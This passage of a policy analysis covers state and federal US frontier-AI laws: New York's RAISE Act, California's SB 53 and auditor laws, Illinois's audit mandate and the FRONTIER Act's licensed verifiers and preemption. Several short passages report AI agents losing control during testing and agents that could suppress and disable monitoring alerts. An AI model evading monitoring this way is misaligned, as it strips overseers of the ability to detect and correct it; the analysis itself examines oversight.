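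The version Hochul first signed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation. It set the threshold for critical harm at 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the agreed changes would replace the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and lower the penalties. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the whole article and substituted a new one. The Assembly passed the bill on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

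Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that New York's amended law closely follows California's SB 53. Much of the wording is identical, including the compute threshold and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. New York will therefore have the same trouble with near misses as California. But it will hear about qualifying incidents much sooner, because companies must report them within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery.

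The larger difference is in who oversees the companies. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which will be able to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must file a statement with the office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's owners and contact details but doesn't assess its models, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day, and the office will publish a list of companies that have filed. The fine is trivial for a company of this size, but a large developer missing from the list would be easy to notice.

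New York's drafting is also slightly tougher. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's must describe how the company "approaches" each one. In New York, the office must agree to any alternative timetable for the summaries on internal use, whereas in California the developer chooses it. The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. However, the New York act has no whistleblower section of its own, which is a serious omission in a law that also relies on companies to describe their own conduct. It gives private citizens no right to sue, and it exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

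Some New York legislators want to go further. A state Senate bill introduced by Senator Gounardes would order the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. This would directly address the main weakness of both laws, which is that a company can comply even if its plan requires very little of it. Another state Senate bill would have an outside verifier check each year whether companies had followed their frameworks and whether their redactions were justified.

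### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, but there is little public information about its results, partly because the law keeps incident reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals annually from 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 the public could not tell from official figures how many incidents companies had reported. The number of published frameworks would be a poor measure of success, because the leading companies were publishing them before the law required it. Better measures would be whether the commitments have become more precise, or whether a company has delayed a release because of them.

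California has acted against a frontier developer, though apparently not under SB 53. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, and refers to compliance with "California laws" without naming SB 53.

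Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither that account nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

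Bonta may have chosen older laws because he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation. Yet part of his case depends on the same idea as SB 53's ban on false statements. The Associated Press reports that he alleges OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. A company's public statements can therefore create legal risk even without an AI statute, so the ban is less new than it first appears. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework is more distinctive, and these accounts don't report Bonta using it.

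The lawsuit also suggests that the state didn't have the information it wanted. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his office's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint describes the company's subpoena responses as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. Even if all 80 incidents happened as Bonta says, SB 53 would not have required a report on each one, because a loss of control that injures nobody is reportable only if it meets another part of the law's definition.

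Another episode comes closer to meeting the reporting threshold. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint says that in early October OpenAI reported finding agents, already in use inside the company, that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did so deceptively, and this materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Because these reports are confidential, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

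## Independent audits: the Illinois law and California's auditor rules

California and New York rely mostly on what developers publish about themselves. On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. He signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In September, California passed two laws that set rules for people who sell AI audits but don't require any developer to buy one.

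### What the Illinois auditor must check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's SB 53. Its audit requirement applies to the same large developers as SB 53, those that use more than 10^26 operations in training and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework on the same ten subjects.

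The auditor must say whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that contains these duties. That section also covers the transparency reports that accompany new models, the summaries of internal-use risk sent to the state's emergency management agency, and the ban on false statements. If the company has materially departed from the rules, the auditor must describe and explain the departure and recommend any improvements. In its report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

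Incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit clause doesn't require auditors to check whether the company reported every critical safety incident. This may be an oversight, because elsewhere the act lets companies follow an equivalent federal law instead only if that law requires audits that cover incident reporting.

The company chooses the auditor, and the state doesn't license or approve auditors. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The company must give the auditor access to everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. But it can require the auditor to read this material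 on the company's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask to see the report, but the company may still redact it. The auditor will therefore know more than the state unless the Attorney General obtains the full version another way, such as by subpoena.

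A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. A company can also be penalized for breaking its published framework. A critical audit report carries no penalty by itself, but if it describes a serious departure from the framework, it could give the Attorney General initial evidence for a case.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and to have an audit both begin a year later. A company that first meets the definition after that has 90 days to comply. An auditor hired in January 2028 would examine a framework that had bound the company in Illinois for only a few weeks, although the company would probably have been under similar duties in California for two years. The act sets no date by which the auditor must finish.

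The bill met little resistance in the legislature. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House 110 to 0 six days later, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could audit, what audits should cover and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

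OpenAI endorsed the bill as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The endorsement is evidence that the big developers don't resist every outside check, though the law lets each developer write its own plan and pick its own auditor.

### Three questions an audit can ask

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that five biologists will spend two days before each release trying to get the model to help them make a dangerous pathogen. An auditor could determine whether the developer followed its plan by checking whether the biologists did the work and whether the developer acted on their results.

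It would not show whether the plan is adequate. Two days might be far too short, or the biologists might lack skills that a real attacker would have. To judge that, the auditor needs a view about how much testing is enough. Judging whether the model is safe requires testing the model itself, and even a model that passes every test might help someone who asks in a way that no tester tried.

The Illinois law requires the auditor to conclude only whether the company followed its plan. The auditor also checks that the plan covers the ten required subjects and reviews the company's internal controls, but a company whose plan demands very little could still get a good report. The plan must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Those assessments come closer to testing the model, but the company decides how extensive they are.

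The Illinois law requires auditors to check a company's compliance, which someone following the news could easily miss. The Washington Examiner headline *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests that auditors will test the models.

Starting with compliance is practical because the auditor can use the company's own plan as the standard. But a more detailed plan gives the auditor more to find fault with, so a yearly audit may strengthen the reason developers already had under California's law to keep their promises vague.

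### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Like the Illinois audit, it concerns compliance, but its definition isn't limited to frontier models.

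Registered auditors may not review their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. No one may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but that ban is not in the enacted text. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

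AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list material gaps in the evidence or access that the auditor had. This is useful, and Illinois has no rule as explicit. But the report goes to the audited company, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it.

SB 813 creates a status for more specialised auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). They must have demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing methods for doing so. The same agency must set criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Of the three laws, SB 813 comes closest to addressing whether a model is safe, and its review of methods could also help in judging whether a developer's plan is adequate. But it doesn't require developers to hire an IVO for either purpose.

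Under earlier versions of SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could have used the certificate as a defence if its model injured someone or damaged property. Legislators first weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, and then removed the presumption too. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows its standards is relevant to such a case but doesn't settle it.

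Removing the defence was probably right, since it would have let a company pay for a certificate and use it against the people its model had harmed. But it also removed the main reason for a developer to hire a verifier. A later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, also counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit. That could have addressed whether safeguards were good enough, not just whether they complied with the law, but it isn't in the enacted text either. The idea of licensed verifiers remains at the federal level in the FRONTIER Act.

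The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit, as the source of the bill. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argued that AI needed more oversight as the public learned about its risks, CIO Dive reported. At a committee hearing on AB 1405, the Transparency Coalition supported the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed it as drafted, according to Citizen Portal. MLex (2026) called the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements, which would explain why the state is regulating auditors before it requires frontier developers to use them.

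### When the company pays its auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for work has a reason to please it. The company can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, and an auditor who wants more clients may benefit from a reputation for leniency. Illinois bans tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the company can pay a flat fee and then hire someone else. Both California laws also allow the audited company to pay its auditor.

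The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

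Gujarat's rules were in some ways stricter than Illinois's. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of collecting and analysing the samples, which suggests auditors often skipped some measurements.

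The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
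- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than a violation or an unusually clean result would have. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

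Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems, they still found the improvement. The change in incentives therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the treated plants also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That drop was modest relative to how widely readings varied, but the dirtiest plants accounted for most of it. Every treated plant got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, and they caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

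### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result most useful for AI is probably that the same audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the company being audited chose them, paid them and checked their work. California's rules, by contrast, are mainly about who the auditor is and how it behaves. Illinois could try something similar to Gujarat by letting the state assign the auditors. Its act already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law, and legislators could add audit fees to that charge. SB 813 says that verifiers may accept "reasonable market rates", but the market rate can be too low to pay for a proper audit, as it was in Gujarat.

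The experiment is less helpful on whether a plan is adequate or a model is safe. Pollution has a legal limit, and another team can sample the same chimney a few days later. Another team could also check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, if the records survived. But there is no agreed measurement it could repeat to check an auditor's opinion that a plan was adequate.

The markets also differ in size. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. Only a handful of AI developers are large enough to need an Illinois audit, so one client could provide much of an auditor's income, which would worsen the conflict of interest. A random draw would help little if only two or three auditors were qualified. Illinois has the advantage of making reports public, which lets journalists and competitors look for auditors who are too lenient.

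The effect of an audit also depends on the penalties behind it. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue has much less to fear from a $1 million fine, so a more reliable audit might not change its conduct as much.

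### Auditors, access and standards

Few people outside the developers have worked on the safety of frontier models, and strict independence rules reduce the number who can serve as auditors. California's 12-month rule excludes some of the people who know a company's systems best. Illinois has no such rule, and it allows an audit firm to rely on outside contractors. California's special treatment of accountants may bring large accounting firms into the market. They know how to examine a company's controls, but most would need to hire technical staff.

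Registration could also be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law caps total fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the state recovered the full estimate from 50 auditors, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could keep out small specialist groups. But the state may charge less, and many more auditors may register because the law also covers other kinds of AI. Supporters of audits can also argue that a yearly requirement creates the demand a new profession needs, and that the late start dates give it time to grow.

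After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's access by asking them to examine only one week of events. An Illinois auditor would be better placed, because the company can't narrow the audit's scope, which is set by statute. But the right to see what is "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit may not include testing the model, since a developer could argue that the auditor needs only the company's records.

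The restrictions on notes and copying make sense for model weights or the results of biological tests, which would be dangerous if stolen, but they are harder to justify for ordinary management records. They could also conflict with California's AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years. An auditor checking compliance with both states' laws might have to keep documents that Illinois law lets the company stop it from taking away.

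The Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional framework for judging the auditors. It warned that a register without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The enacted law partly reflects this objection, requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where appropriate ones exist. The Illinois law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which can guide how an auditor gathers evidence and reports on it but not how thoroughly a developer should test for weapons risks.

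The Transparency Coalition responded that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check a company's books against and because, as Duflo and colleagues point out, financial auditing has the same conflict of interest over who pays the auditor. The coalition's more modest claim that AB 1405 is "a good first step" is easier to defend.

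To develop better standards, SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to review its criteria regularly. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but IVOs would assess the companies that employ them.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers and doesn't think the government should leave safety to the companies. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told AP that models were becoming harder to oversee as they grew more powerful, and that it was getting harder to understand why they acted as they did. The White House accord that six technology chiefs signed in September also provides for outside auditors, but only on a voluntary basis.

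Purser's argument is a good reason to start before the standards are complete. It also suggests that auditors will need to do more than read company records, because those records can't contain what the developer's staff missed. At OpenAI, the behaviour behind the July intrusion had emerged more than two months earlier. A yearly audit might have found weak controls over internal testing, but unless it fell in that interval, it would have come too early to detect the behaviour or too late to stop the attack.

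## The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the bill, licensed private bodies would judge at least twice a year whether the biggest developers' plans and safeguards are good enough. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own plan. The bill would also stop states from enforcing much of their own law on the same subjects, and most of the argument about the bill is over this provision.

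### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers by computation, revenue and spending. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. (The bill's text prints the number as "10✖26", which is 260, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* gives 10^26.) A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Companies in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones.

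Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model above the threshold. Over 36 months, Alder had $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI, while Birch had $40 million in revenue and spent $2 billion.

| Duty | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
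| Obey emergency orders | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Send the government summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Yes | No |
| Register with the Commerce Department | Yes | No |
| Hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) | Yes | No |

Alder is in the top tier because it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. Birch has spent twice what the middle tier requires, but it fails the revenue test by $10 million, so five of the eight duties don't apply to it. At Heim and Koessler's prices, Birch's spending would pay for about 28 training runs at the threshold.

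Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for sparing start-ups by tying coverage to research spending, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But the spending test alone would spare start-ups. The revenue test mostly exempts well-funded laboratories that have little to sell yet, and a model can be dangerous even if it has earned its developer no money.

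If Birch used its model only internally, it wouldn't even have to produce a transparency report, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report incidents, including those involving internal use. Once its revenue over 36 months passed $50 million, it would join the middle tier at the start of the next month. It would then have to publish a framework and hire an auditor within 90 days or by a year after the bill's enactment, whichever was later.

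The revenue test includes affiliates, which would normally stop a rich company from avoiding the test by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with few sales. But the bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only companies connected "through an intermediary", so read literally, it might exclude a laboratory that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake.

The middle tier still covers companies that the states exempt from most duties, because $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year, far below the states' threshold of $500 million.

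The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. When reviewing the thresholds, the Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms. Such improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that.

### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

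The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same figures for casualties and damage. It adds help in making cyber weapons, and counts any assistance that isn't publicly available, even if giving it wouldn't take an expert. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

A large developer's framework would have to cover nine subjects, including how the company decides that a capability could be catastrophic and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Unlike the California and New York laws, the FRONTIER Act calls for minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary would have to set within 180 days and review every year. The requirements would have to address all nine subjects, but their effect would depend on the Under Secretary, who could set demanding standards or merely ask companies to describe what they do.

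The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois model, and the company again chooses the auditor. It is slightly narrower, since the auditor must report on compliance with the framework and on internal controls but need not cover the company's transparency reports. The bill is unclear about whether the government sees the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted version, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing.

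The bill's rules on incidents are much stronger than California's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident, including theft of model weights and loss of control, require no harm. It also notes that the bill allows 72 hours for a report, down from 15 days in the June draft it grew from. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have counted as a loss of control if the main model was above the compute threshold. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company and the government could disagree about less dramatic cases.

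Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month of delay could cost $30 million. State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue for these fines, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

### What a licensed verifier would do

An IVO would judge whether Alder's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models that Alder used only internally.

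To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must also submit its proposed tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new models, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. An assessment would then go through these steps:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time.
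2. Alder has 14 days to tell the IVO what it is doing about any recommended corrections.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether Alder's response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO learns something that overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must send a new report within seven days. If it decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

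When the danger isn't imminent, the IVO has much less power. The bill sets fines for companies that don't hire an IVO, deny it access or ignore its reports, but none for rejecting a correction. Alder could apparently reply that it disagreed, accept an unfavourable opinion and continue as before. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules might close this gap, but the phrase may refer only to the conduct of IVOs.

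Alder would choose its IVO, and the bill doesn't provide for anyone else to pay it. This creates the same conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found among pollution auditors in Gujarat, but the bill does more about it than the Illinois law does. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored.

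People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier could therefore lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims. Few firms might take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but the bill could have capped damages instead.

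The IVO requirement has no fixed start date. It would start a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, so it would never start if no applicant qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are of the industry.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

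An IVO must judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The most natural reading is a comparison of expected values:

probability × size of the benefits > probability × size of the catastrophes

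Suppose Alder's model is certain to bring $40 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. The test allows more danger from a more useful model, so one with $200 billion in benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of the same disaster.

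Passing the test also doesn't depend on whether another safeguard would be worth its cost. If Alder could spend $100 million to cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, it would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion, but the model has already passed without that safeguard. The duty of reasonable care in California's vetoed SB 1047 would probably have required it. An IVO could still recommend it, but the bill's standard doesn't require it.

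The bill doesn't explain whose benefits count, whether they include the developer's profits, or how to compare money with lives. The probability of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. Drug regulators, whose reviews Gary Marcus had offered as a model, can look at trials on thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree by a factor of ten. The developer would also supply much of the evidence about the benefits, and it has an incentive to be optimistic.

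Some weighing of benefits against risks is unavoidable, because a rule that accepted no risk would forbid every powerful model. The bill at least gives the judgement about each developer to an outside body, the IVO. The Under Secretary would influence that judgement by approving the IVO's methods and setting minimum requirements for frameworks. The public would see a redacted report afterwards. Because estimates of benefits and risks are so uncertain, the choice of methods could decide many cases. It would be better if the Under Secretary had to publish and defend a common method for producing these estimates.

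### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, without having to weigh the model's benefits. Any frontier developer, including Birch, could receive such an order. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gave the government no such power over internal use.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but could choose the hearing officer.

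If Birch asked for a hearing on the tenth day, the Secretary could take until day 40 to decide. That would leave five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days and need a written finding that gives its factual basis. The Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts.

Courts could review an order only after it became final, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The case would go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a standard that usually favours the government. Apparently, no court could review a provisional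 order that lapsed without becoming final, but the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to 10 years in prison. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions.

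The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of severe harm. On a literal reading, a model that could already help someone build a biological weapon poses a present risk even if nobody is planning an attack. A cautious Secretary might like that breadth, but one who disliked a particular company could abuse it. The bill reduces this danger by making these orders the only means for the president or any other federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

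### How preemption came into the bill

Supporters of preemption had already failed in Congress twice. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans later dropped another preemption provision from the annual defence bill, according to Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

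President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in court, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled.

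The White House also pressured state legislators directly. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

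Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It was much broader than the FRONTIER Act, covering the workforce, AI literacy and international standards as well as frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed parts of the draft.

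On 16 June, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress asking it to remove the three-year freeze. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that technology companies would use the provision in court to strike down state laws.

The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on general laws. The FRONTIER Act omits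 the June draft's employee protections, but SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because the clause doesn't mention them.

The meaning of "new" is unclear. It could refer only to obligations that states create after the federal law passes, which would not affect existing laws. But the sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A court would have to decide how much weight to give that summary.

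The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates, because it covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. The bill wouldn't require a safety framework from Birch, and California couldn't lower its own revenue threshold to require one. States also couldn't require safety plans from makers of smaller, specialised models, which Newsom had warned could be just as dangerous as larger ones.

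### One national standard or many

Companies usually sell the same model in every state, and a catastrophe wouldn't be confined to one state. Representative Scott Peters, another co-sponsor, said the bill would give developers uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The Commerce Department could also consider classified information about foreign threats that a state agency may never see. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* reports that even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill and signed the June letter, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026).

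The industry's case also rests on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

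Those figures cover AI laws in general, so they are of little use in judging this bill. Only a few state laws deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models, and those in California, New York and Illinois closely resemble each other. Where they differ, a company can often comply with all of them by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued at a conference on 1 December that inconsistent rules were especially costly for small businesses. His point is fair for AI laws in general, but the three state laws exempt small developers from most duties.

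Some state laws do conflict, such as those of California and Illinois on the documents that auditors keep. Butler thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. That wouldn't settle conflicts between two states' laws, so Congress would have to write a rule for them.

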